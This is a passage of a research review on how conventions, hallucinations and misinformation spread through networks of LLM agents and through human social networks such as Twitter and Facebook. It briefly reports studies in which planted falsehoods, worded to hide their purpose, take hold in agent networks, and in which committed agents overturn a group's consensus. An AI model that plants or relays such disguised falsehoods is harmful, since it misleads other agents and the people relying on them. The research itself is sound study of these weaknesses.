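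Changing how players are chosen could test this. Passaro and colleagues also ran games in which the simulation picks a random agent and then one of its contacts. Their equations imply that a typical hub would then play about five times as often as a low-degree agent, instead of nearly thirteen times. If volume explains the advantage, sources on hubs should have a higher critical fraction under this rule. The paper reports results under this rule only for how conventions form, without persistent sources.

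### Lasting neighbours also matter

Placing the sources at random lets us compare how easily different networks are overturned. Passaro and colleagues expected the critical fraction to be lowest in a regular network, where every agent has four links, and to rise through the near-homogeneous, heterogeneous and complete networks, in that order. The next table gives the median critical fractions as percentages. The preferred word is the one agents usually settle on when they form a convention on the complete network.

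| Model | Word to overturn | Regular | Near-homogeneous | Heterogeneous | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 28.8 |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42.2 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 43.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 23.0 |
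| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 30.7 | 28.2 | 25.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The expected order held in five of the eight combinations. It reversed in one, where sources tried to overturn Llama's preferred words. Those words were easiest to overturn in the complete network and hardest in the regular network. The other two showed no clear trend. Mean degree rises from 4.00 to 4.76 to 8.64 across the three sparser networks, so even where the order held, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of degree heterogeneity from that of the number of links.

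The regular and complete networks probably differ because agents in the regular network repeatedly meet the same few partners. Unequal degrees can't explain the differences, because all agents within each network have the same number of links. If 12.8% of agents are sources chosen at random, an ordinary agent in a large complete network meets a source in about 12.8% of its games. In the regular network, about 58% of ordinary agents have no source among their four contacts, while about 8% have at least two and hear the rival word in at least half of their games. Those agents may switch first and then help convert their neighbours.

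In a control, Passaro and colleagues redrew all links at random before every game but kept each agent's number of links the same. Agents with many links still played more often, but none had lasting neighbours. An effect that remains under this rewiring can come from the number of links alone, whereas one that disappears depends on having the same neighbours over time.

They applied the control to populations that began without a convention and had no persistent sources. On the heterogeneous network with fixed links, low-degree agents typically took about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach a given rate of matching words. By that point, the hubs had played about 8.4 times as many games. At a success rate of 80%, rewiring barely changed the hubs' lead, so their degree alone accounts for it.

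At a success rate of 60%, replacing lasting neighbours through rewiring still delayed low-degree agents by 15% and hubs by only 4%, because an agent with a few steady partners can reach agreement with them before the wider population settles. These local agreements later slow the rest of the network. Across 42 combinations of model and word pair, rewiring shortened the median time to consensus by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases.

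Agents' degrees are not always enough to predict whether a population reaches consensus, as Llama's pair "young" and "old" shows. Populations on the complete network never reached consensus on this pair, and those on the heterogeneous network did so in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with more. On the near-homogeneous and regular networks, every run reached consensus at every size up to 100,000 agents. When Passaro and colleagues redrew the links of the near-homogeneous and regular networks before each game, no run reached consensus, although every agent kept the same degree. A measure computed only from degrees, such as degree heterogeneity, would have the same value whether the links were fixed or redrawn, so it couldn't predict this difference.

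The network can also change which convention wins, though it rarely does. In 40 of the 42 combinations, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions were word pairs tested with GPT-4o. When the words were "she" and "he", "she" won every run on complete networks of more than 1,000 agents, while "he" won 95% of runs on regular networks of 10,000 agents and every run on regular networks of 100,000.

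Passaro and colleagues didn't apply the rewiring control to the experiments with persistent sources. The link-end calculation uses only degrees, which suggests that the order of the placements would stay the same under rewiring. The critical fractions would probably change, because a regular network with constantly redrawn links behaves like a complete one, and fixed regular and complete networks had different critical fractions for most models.

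### Hallucinations from central agents

A convention has no true answer, so an agent in the naming game knows nothing that could lead it to reject the sources' word. The closest equivalent is the model's preference for one of the words. On the complete network, the preferred word was harder to overturn in 34 of 44 cases. A fact that a model knows well might be similarly hard to overturn, perhaps even for sources on hubs, but the naming game can't test this.

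Two studies examine network position using questions that have a correct answer. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let the agents help build the network. The simulation proposes pairs of agents, with a bias toward the type that already communicates most. One agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate. The other accepts or refuses, and sets how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort the link gets.

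The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but its default settings give about 54, because they start with four agents and add one in about half of 100 steps. After the last step, the links stay fixed and the agents exchange messages for five rounds. All agents in this test used Gemini-3.5-Flash, and the results are averages over 50 questions.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy report that hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached a larger share of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. Correct evidence also spread better from central agents. The text doesn't give the size of these differences, and the caption of the plotted results describes a different comparison, between networks whose prominent agents are reliable and networks whose prominent agents are not. Over the rounds, truthful answers became more common in the first kind of network and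 hallucinations became more common in the second. This result is consistent with an effect of the source's position, but it doesn't come from comparing the same falsehood at two positions in one network.

Their centrality measure also differs from the standard ones because it divides the amount of communication an agent sends by the amount it receives. An agent that sends two units and receives half a unit scores 4, while one that sends and receives 20 units each way scores 1. A high-scoring agent therefore sends much more than it receives, but doesn't necessarily have many contacts.

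*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) varied position more directly. In its basic set-up, 100 agents running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had ten rounds to answer a question whose evidence was spread across different documents. Each agent could choose a correct answer, a wrong answer or "don't know". At least 35% of the agents received a document with the correct information, and the rest received a random document, which could be correct, incorrect, incomplete or empty. The number of agents that read each agent's answers followed a power law, with a limit of 50.

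Jain and colleagues tested agents on questions about 30 books in chains, trees and power-law networks, and varied whether influential or less influential agents had the correct documents. Influential agents were those at the start of a chain, near the root of a tree or with a high degree in a power-law network. More agents ended with the correct answer when the influential ones had the correct documents. Giving these documents to less influential agents changed the result little. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or how much it varied between questions.

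When Jain and colleagues distributed the documents at random, outcomes varied more in the power-law network than in the chain or the tree, as one would expect if the result depends on which documents a few hubs happen to receive. Their comparison of random networks fits this explanation less well. They conclude that power-law networks spread facts better than networks in which every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, but they also report that outcomes became more extreme as they raised the exponent of the power law, which makes hubs rarer. If hubs were the main reason for extreme outcomes, raising the exponent should have made outcomes less extreme.

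*From Spark to Fire* also reports that a single planted falsehood does much more damage when it enters at a structurally central agent. In most of the paper's settings, a plain false claim almost never took hold, while one worded to suit the sender's role and hide its purpose often did.

### Position, capability or message volume?

The source's degree, meaning its number of connections, is a better-supported predictor of spread than any measure of the whole network. In the naming-game experiments, sources on hubs were at least as effective as randomly placed ones in every condition, across four models and eleven word pairs, while the ranking of the networks changed from model to model. In studies of factual questions, better-connected sources were also more effective, but those studies don't provide a comparable estimate of the effect's size.

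Differences in capability could in principle explain the effect, if more capable agents tend to occupy the central positions. They can't explain it in the naming game, because all ordinary agents in a population follow the same policy and the sources only repeat a word. They are also an unlikely explanation in the placement test by Jain and colleagues, which moved the documents between agents of the same model. Capability can still add to the effect of position. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues mixed models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and more agents reached the truth when the larger models had the higher degrees.

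In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's results, the effect of position is harder to separate from the qualities of the agents. Stronger models usually became more central than weaker ones, but agents in the "Explainer" role became more central than those in the "Verifier" role even when the Verifiers used the stronger model. The receiving agents also saw the name of the sender's model and were instructed to judge its reliability partly by how persuasive and confident its message was. An agent that writes persuasively would therefore become central, and it might also spread a falsehood well from any other position.

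Message volume is a more serious alternative explanation. It accounts for most of the hubs' advantage in the naming game, and Zhang and Krishnamurthy include it in their centrality measure. They also cut how much Explainers communicated to Verifiers. Truthfulness rose modestly when the Explainers were the less reliable agents, but a similar cut lowered it in networks where the prominent agents were reliable. How much an agent says can therefore affect truthfulness even when most of its links stay in place.

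When Jain and colleagues raised the message limit for all agents from a bare answer to 50 and then 100 tokens, the share of agents with the correct answer rose from 54% to 63% and then 70% on the book questions. Every agent had the same limit, so hubs owed their influence to reaching more readers rather than to writing longer messages.

Hubs may also respond differently to what their contacts share. Baumann and Starnini found that agents with more contacts typically share a post when a smaller fraction of those contacts have shared it. A falsehood that starts at the edge of the network could then spread through a hub more easily than the threshold model with a fixed fraction predicts, so the starting point would matter less.

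It remains unclear which kind of centrality matters. Passaro and colleagues ranked agents only by degree, and in randomly connected networks, the agents with the most links usually have high closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality too. The chains in Jain and colleagues' experiment suggest that degree is not the whole explanation. If each agent in a chain passes its answer only to the next, every agent except the last has one reader, but the first agent's answer can reach everyone, while an answer from near the end can reach only the few agents after it.

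## Can spread be predicted from the graph alone?

Baumann and Starnini simulated four political posts on the same sets of 1,000-agent networks. On one type of network, the post that spread most easily reached half of the agents when about 6% of them shared it at the start, while the post that spread least easily needed about 21%. No measure of the network could explain that difference, because the links were the same for both posts.

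The graph leaves out the response function $f(m,k)$, here the probability that an agent shares a post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini measured this function one agent at a time and used it to predict how far the posts would spread.

### Measuring how one agent responds

The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The posts read "Migration must be limited," "Migration must be stopped," "The police should be defunded," and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun."

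Two of the three network types link agents at random, averaging two contacts per agent in the sparse version and five in the denser one. The third type has hubs, the largest with 155 contacts, though most of its agents have three to five.

Each run began with a random set of agents, the seeds, that had already shared the post. Whenever the number of sharers among an agent's contacts grew, the agent answered YES or NO to sharing the post too, and could not take back a YES. Its prompt contained the post, the number of peers it followed who supported the post, and an instruction to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions between 2% and 26% for almost every combination of post and network.

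Each decision was a separate query without memory, so the answer could depend only on the post, $m$ and $k$. This made it possible to measure $f(m,k)$ outside the network by sending the same prompt 200 times for each pair of values and counting the YES answers. Covering the numbers of contacts found in the networks took about two million queries per post.

The agents followed neither a pure fraction rule nor a pure count rule. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, whereas an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. Hubs therefore need more of their contacts to have shared than other agents do, but a much smaller proportion of them.

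Earlier work had found a related effect in groups where everyone sees everyone else's opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, fitted agents' choices between two arbitrary options with the curve

$$P=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\beta\,d)\right],$$

where $d$ is the share of the group that supports an option minus the share that opposes it, and $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. For most models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew. An agent that follows the majority less strictly also joins a minority more often. If 20% of the group supports an option, $P$ is 0.03 with $\beta=3$ and 0.23 with $\beta=1$. This can explain only part of the result for hubs, though, because the curve never gives a minority option a probability above one half.

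### From one decision to a cascade

An agent may face the same post several times, so $f(m,k)$ is not yet the probability that it has shared by the end. An agent with $m$ sharing contacts has had $m$ chances to share, one at each count from 1 to $m$, and it has held back only if it declined every time. The probability that it has shared is therefore

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr).$$

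If $f$ had the same value $\beta$ at every count, this would be the formula for simple contagion, $1-(1-\beta)^m$.

Consider an agent with three contacts that could share the post about the police. The measured probability that an agent shares this post after one contact has shared it is 0.23. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 0.60 after two contacts have shared it and 0.95 after three.

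1. After the first contact shares, the agent has shared with probability 0.23.
2. After the second, it has declined both times with probability $0.77\times0.40=0.308$, so it has shared with probability 0.692.
3. After the third, it has declined every time with probability $0.308\times0.05=0.015$, so it has shared with probability 0.985.

To get from one agent to the whole network, let $u$ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares the post. Either that agent was a seed, or enough of its other contacts shared to bring it along. Each of those contacts also shares with probability $u$, so $u$ appears on both sides of the equation:

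$$u=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k\frac{k\,p_k}{\langle k\rangle}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}u^m(1-u)^{k-1-m}F(m,k).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the seed fraction and $p_k$ is the fraction of agents with $k$ contacts. The factor $k p_k/\langle k\rangle$ appears because links lead to well-connected agents more often. The inner sum averages $F$ over how many of the agent's $k-1$ other contacts might have shared. Solving the equation means starting with $u=0$ and repeatedly replacing $u$ with the value of the right-hand side until it stops changing. A similar average over all $k$ contacts then gives the final fraction of agents that have shared the post.

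The result can be very sensitive to a single value of the response function. Suppose each agent in a large random network has three contacts and 5% of the agents are seeds. With the probabilities from the example above, $u$ settles at 0.092 and the post reaches 12% of the agents. If only the response to a first sharer changes, from 0.23 to the 0.82 measured for the post about guns, $u$ settles at 0.907 and the post reaches 98% of the agents.

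The two cases differ so much because each new sharer brings in more agents in the second. A new sharer in this network has two other contacts, so it brings in an average of $2\times0.23=0.46$ agents in the first case and $2\times0.82=1.64$ in the second. When this average is above 1, even a very small seed can grow into a large cascade. This is Watts's cascade condition, with a measured probability in place of his division of agents into vulnerable and not vulnerable.

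### The same network, different posts

The next table gives the measured response to a single sharer and the predicted tipping seed, the seed fraction at which a post reaches half of the agents.

| Post | Sharing after 1 of 2 contacts | Sharing after 1 of 3 contacts | Tipping seed, sparse random | Tipping seed, denser random | Tipping seed, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
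| Migration limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Police defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The full simulations with live agents gave similar values. Across posts, the tipping seed ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs, a factor of 2.6, and from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network, a factor of 3.5. The predicted tipping seed of a single post changes by a factor of about two to four between networks, excluding the post that never tipped on the sparse one. The choice of post therefore mattered about as much as the choice of network in this experiment. Replacing "limited" with "stopped" in the post about migration doubled the tipping seed.

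Which network was most vulnerable also depended on the post. Three posts tipped most easily on the network with hubs and least easily on the sparse random network, which matches the order given by the degree-based epidemic threshold, $1/(H\langle k\rangle)$. But the post about guns tipped most easily on the sparse network, where most agents have few contacts and a single sharer is often enough to persuade them.

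A low tipping seed does not necessarily mean that a post reaches more agents. On the sparse network, the post about guns jumped to about 73% of the agents. In a random network this sparse, about a fifth of the agents lie outside the main connected part, so a cascade cannot reach them unless their own part contains a seed. Which network is most vulnerable can therefore depend on whether vulnerability is measured by how few seeds a cascade needs or by how many agents it reaches.

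Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the post about guns still gets an unusual response when it is reworded. One of their rules could also distort the measurements. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, they drew YES or NO at random, so a post that the model always refused to judge would appear to have a sharing probability of one half.

### Can one average response stand in for all agents?

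Measuring $f(m,k)$ for every number of contacts takes many measurements, and a single curve for all agents would take far fewer. To test this, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network and repeated the prediction. On the network with hubs, the predicted cascade size was off by an average of 17% to 38% of all agents.

The average was inaccurate because it gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that many. In the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of agents but received 94% of the weight, so the average curve resembled a hub's response. It predicted that seeding 1% of agents or fewer could start a large cascade, whereas the full response function predicted tipping points between 4% and 13% of agents.

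Weighted averages of the curves give smaller errors than a plain average. Weighting the curves by how many agents have each number of contacts reduces the error on the network with hubs to between 0.08 and 0.15. Weighting them by how often a link leads to an agent with that number of contacts gives an error of 0.04 to 0.15. Using the response of the best-connected agents for everyone, which imitates a measurement in one large group, works worse than the plain average in nearly every case. If agents apply that response to the fraction of sharers, every post takes over every network from a seed of 0.5%. If they apply it to the number of sharers, hardly any post spreads beyond its seeds.

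Degree heterogeneity ($H$) predicts how large the plain average's error is. Baumann and Starnini began with networks in which everyone has seven contacts and moved links toward better-connected agents without adding any. As $H$ rose from 1 to about 1.5, the error rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini tested whether the error is the product of one number for the network and one for the response, which would make it possible to calculate a correction without measuring the full response function. They summarised each post by the typical distance between its measured response and a rule based only on the fraction of sharers. This distance was nearly the same for all four posts, from 0.13 to 0.15, but on the same network, the ratio of the error to this distance typically differed by a factor of about two between posts.

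Two posts can have equally large errors overall and still produce very different cascades, because agents encounter some situations far more often than others, and errors in the common situations affect sharing more. Suppose a tenth of all contacts have shared. An agent with five contacts then sees exactly one sharer with probability 0.33 and exactly four with probability 0.0005. An error of 0.2 in the response to one sharer shifts the agent's overall probability of sharing by 0.066, while an equal error in the response to four sharers shifts it by about 0.0001.

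The direction of the error can vary too. On the sparse network, the average curve overestimated the spread of three posts but underestimated the spread of the post about guns by up to half the population. Errors matter most near the tipping point, where each extra sharer sets off a long chain of others, so the hardest outcome to predict is whether a post takes off at all.

The test concerned prediction errors, but the same reasoning applies to spread itself. The network determines how often an agent with five contacts sees one of them share a claim, or an agent with fifty sees ten share it, and the response function determines what the agent does next. A graph measure can therefore indicate how large an effect might be, but the actual size, and sometimes the direction, also depends on the agent and the claim.

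### How well do measured responses predict other systems?

The predictions matched most of the simulations closely, but Baumann and Starnini point out that this was to be expected. Their agents had no memory and saw only $m$, $k$ and the post, so the measurement captured everything they could react to. But the post about the police spread somewhat earlier than predicted, and on the two random networks its spread was closer to the prediction from the average curve. This is puzzling because the measurement and the simulation used identical prompts.

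*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on agents that exchange short arguments. In most runs, 32 agents answered mathematics problems or judged political statements over eight rounds. Each link was either friendly or unfriendly, and agents received messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts in separate inboxes. The researchers fitted a rule in which an agent's next answer depends on its own leaning and on how many contacts of each kind hold each answer. They used random networks to fit the rule, then applied it to networks that were not used in the fitting.

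On new random networks, the rule predicted agents' next answers with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86% across four small models, where guessing would score 50%. A rule that used only the whole group's average opinion scored 54% to 73%. With GPT-4o-mini, the network-based rule also worked on lattices and another family of networks that it had not been fitted on.

The network-based rule's advantage shrank when the rules had to predict a whole run from the starting answers alone. On mathematics problems, it scored 61% to 68% and the average-opinion rule scored 56% to 68%. For three of the four models, the two scores differed by no more than about three points. Much of the advantage may come from knowing which contacts are friendly, which degree, diameter and clustering do not measure.

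The approach also works with larger models. El and colleagues mixed 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 running DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the fitted rule predicted next answers on new questions with about 80% to 82% accuracy. However, repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended in different group outcomes, which limits what any rule can predict.

Outcomes can differ between models and topics even when every agent sees every other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured nine models' responses to 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added a bias term to the earlier curve:

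$$P=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\bigl(\beta(d+h)\bigr)\right],$$

where $h$ is the model's own preference. If $\beta$ is large enough compared with $h$, a group can stay on the side its members would not choose by themselves.

In one test, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. The group switched sides after experimenters added 35 agents that always defended the other view, and it did not switch back when those agents were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, groups returned to self-identification even when most agents started on the other side. All these groups were complete networks of 50 ordinary agents, so graph measures cannot distinguish them.

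Baumann and Starnini's formula has two further limits when applied to the agent networks in most misinformation experiments. It assumes a large network, while many of those experiments use six agents. In a coordination game studied in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), simulations converged on the predictions of a comparable theory only above a critical group size. The formula also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another, which holds in the two random networks, where expected clustering is at most about 0.005. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) derives the conditions under which clustering enlarges or shrinks a cascade.

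### What changes the response to a false claim?

The posts in Baumann and Starnini's experiment are opinions, and the prompt asked agents to seek engagement, not accuracy. On the mathematics problems, which have correct answers, El and colleagues found that agents with the correct answer influenced their contacts more than agents with a wrong one. Groups whose majority was wrong at the start switched to the correct answer more often than groups whose majority was right switched to a wrong one.

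*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* provides more direct evidence about falsehoods. Becker, Wahle and colleagues gave some agents a short passage supporting a wrong answer, without telling them it might be false. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a single agent lost after reading such a passage written by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
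|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Moral judgement | 27 | 43 | 32 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 17 | 29 | 24 |

The same kind of passage did two to three times as much damage on moral questions as on factual ones. False passages about a different question usually had little effect, so the agents were not simply distracted by extra text. Rewriting a falsehood as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda changed little, but the model that wrote it mattered. GLM's loss on commonsense questions was 29 points when Llama wrote the passage and about 50 when GLM or GPT-OSS did.

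The researchers then had three agents debate each question, using only the passages that two other models had judged misleading. All three agents could read one another's answers, so the graph was always the same. On commonsense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving true passages to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. Truth therefore spread more effectively than falsehood on these questions, although the difference was smaller on factual questions and absent there for GLM.

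Speaking order also mattered, and a graph that records only who reads whom does not include it. Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Debate also did not protect the group from a single misinformed agent. The researchers compared it with a majority vote among three agents that had read the same passages but never spoke to one another. With one misinformed agent, debate was no better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Discussion gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the two agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the vote, though not for every model and task. The same links can therefore spread an error or help correct it, depending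 on how many agents start out misinformed.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change how a falsehood spreads, even if the links between agents stay the same. When all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, warning them that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

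The model that receives a message can matter more than the model that sends it. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired open-weight models on three text classification tasks and measured how far one model moved toward another's conflicting answer. Influence varied about twice as much between receivers as between senders, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. A model's consistency when working alone is also a poor guide to how it will respond to its contacts. On sarcasm detection, Gemma 3 27B almost always gave the same label when alone, but shifted by an average of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 when paired. GPT-OSS-20B was much less consistent alone but shifted by only 0.28.

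Results from tests with copies of one model may not hold for mixed groups either. Laustsen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other models than to copies of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible. They counted any shift toward the other model's answer, right or wrong, so their results describe susceptibility to disagreement in general.

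An agent's persona and the subject of the message also matter. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues passed ten news articles along chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the text it received. A separate model counted how many of ten factual questions each rewrite no longer answered correctly, and the researchers averaged this count over each chain.

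When all 30 agents in a chain had the same persona, the average ranged from below 2 for personas such as a neutral news agency or a medical expert to about 5.5 for a young parent. It also varied by article, from below 1 for an education article to 4.2 for a crime article. Every chain had the same length and shape, so no graph measure could account for these differences.

Chains with randomly mixed personas scored worse than the single-persona results would suggest. The average score exceeded 3 in 85% of mixed chains, compared with 31% of single-persona chains. One likely reason is that later agents can seldom recover a fact once an earlier agent has dropped it, so a few careless agents can degrade the text for all the agents after them. The score also counts omissions as misinformation, so an agent that shortened an article would raise the score even if it added nothing false.

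## What predicts the spread of falsehood and persuasion in human networks?

False news on Twitter spread further than true news between 2006 and 2017, although the people who passed it on had fewer followers. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and the unbroken chains of retweets that began with it. About 3 million people tweeted or retweeted the stories. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories, and their verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time.

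For each cascade, the researchers measured its size (the number of people involved), depth (the length of the longest chain of retweets) and breadth (the largest number of people at any one depth). They also calculated structural virality, the mean distance between all pairs of people in the cascade. A cascade of 100 people has a structural virality of 1.98 if 99 of them retweet the original post directly, and 33.7 if they form a single chain.

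False stories scored higher on all four measures. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

Degree doesn't explain why false news travelled further than true news. Users who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts and tweeted less than users who spread true news. These gaps were small, and the two groups' cumulative distributions of follower counts never differed by more than about 10 percentage points. But the gaps would lead us to expect true news to travel further. Falsehoods were still 70% more likely to be retweeted after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity and account age.

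Vosoughi and colleagues suspect that false rumours spread more than true ones because they are more novel. False rumours differed more from the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets. Their claim that network structure favoured the truth goes further than their data, because they compared how many followers users had and how many accounts they followed, but not clustering, diameter or any centrality measure other than degree.

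### Comparing cascades of the same size

Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, so false stories might have deeper cascades only because more of their cascades are large. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this by comparing true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people.

The next table shows how the comparison works, with invented numbers for 100 false and 100 true cascades.

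| Stories | Cascades of 10 people | Their mean depth | Cascades of 100 people | Their mean depth | Mean depth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 60 | 2 | 40 | 5 | 3.2 |
| True | 90 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |

False cascades have a mean depth of 3.2 retweets, compared with 2.3 for true cascades. Matching on size pairs each true cascade with a false one of the same size. The matched false sample has 90 small cascades and 10 large ones, and its mean depth is also 2.3, so the whole difference came from the larger number of big false cascades.

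Similarly, the reported differences in shape between true and false news cascades on Twitter largely disappeared once Juul and Ugander matched the cascades on size. They conclude that the two kinds of news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness, meaning how readily one person's post leads others to share it.

A simple model shows why infectiousness can change a cascade's size without changing its shape at a given size. Suppose each sharer prompts a random number of others to share, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. The probability of a particular tree of $n$ people, in which person $i$ prompts $c_i$ others, is

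$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{c_i}}{c_i!}=e^{-\lambda n}\,\lambda^{n-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_i!}.$$

The exponent of $\lambda$ is $n-1$ because everyone except the original poster joined through exactly one other person. Trees of the same size have identical terms with $\lambda$, so these cancel when we compare the trees' probabilities. In a cascade of three people, for example, the story either passes along a chain or goes from the poster to both of the others. The chain is twice as likely, whatever $\lambda$ is.

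Cascade size, however, depends strongly on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the mean cascade has $1/(1-\lambda)$ people, so raising $\lambda$ by 70%, from 0.50 to 0.85, increases the mean from 2 people to 6.7.

This model ignores differences in follower numbers and overlaps between audiences, so real cascades may not behave this way. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* reports that cascades of videos, images, news and petitions differ in structure even when matched on size.

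If true and false stories that each reach 100 people travel by similar routes, demoting hubs or flagging long chains would slow both, as Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*. He favours measures that make people less likely to pass on falsehoods in particular, such as prompts to consider accuracy before sharing.

Attaching a fact-check to a post seems to change how the post spreads. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) examines the notes that users of X (formerly Twitter) write on misleading posts. It estimates what would have happened without a note by combining the histories of similar posts. Posts with notes received fewer reposts, and their cascades were shallower, but no narrower, than those of comparable posts with similar reach.

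All these measurements describe the tree of people who shared a story, not the network of followers through which it could have travelled. Neither Vosoughi and colleagues nor Juul and Ugander tested whether a falsehood spreads further in a follower network with a smaller diameter or higher clustering.

The trees are also partly guesswork, because Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original poster and don't show who passed the post to whom. Researchers have to reconstruct the missing steps, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. Depth and structural virality depend on those steps but size does not, so the finding that false stories reach more people is more reliable than any claim about the shape of their cascades.

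### A different result on Facebook

Facebook records whose post a user reshared, which removes most of this guesswork. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) used these records to study about 1 billion posts that adults in the United States reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Their detailed analysis covers the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these posts false.

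Matching on size did not remove the difference here. At equal size, misinformation cascades were deeper and had higher structural virality than other cascades. They also grew more slowly, the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues had found. Nor were they larger on average, with 682 reshares compared with 919 for all posts in this group. (They were larger than posts with otherwise similar characteristics, such as topic and type of account.)

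The likely reason is that Facebook had limited the spread of misinformation through hubs. A user can have at most 5,000 friends and has 495 on average, while Pages, the accounts that celebrities and news outlets use, have no limit and average almost 18,000 followers. During the study, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but it did not do this to users. Users started 89% of the false cascades, which then had to pass from friend to friend.

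González-Bailón and colleagues could not test this explanation directly, because the policy stayed in place throughout the period. They suggest checking whether the deep cascades disappeared after Facebook extended the penalty to users in 2021.

Degree still predicted how many people saw a false post. Among misinformation posts with at least 100 reshares, 10.6% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those from users. Most people who see a post never reshare it, so a study that counts only reshares can miss much of a high-degree account's effect.

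The friendship network can't explain how much the spread of misinformation on Facebook varied over time. The number of large misinformation cascades fell by about 90% between July and the start of December 2020, and views came close to zero just before the November election. Friendships can hardly have changed that much in five months. González-Bailón and colleagues think stricter moderation is the simplest explanation, although they lacked a full record of what Facebook did. They also had no access to the friendship network, so they could not calculate the clustering or centrality of the people who spread misinformation.

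### How a few accounts share most false news

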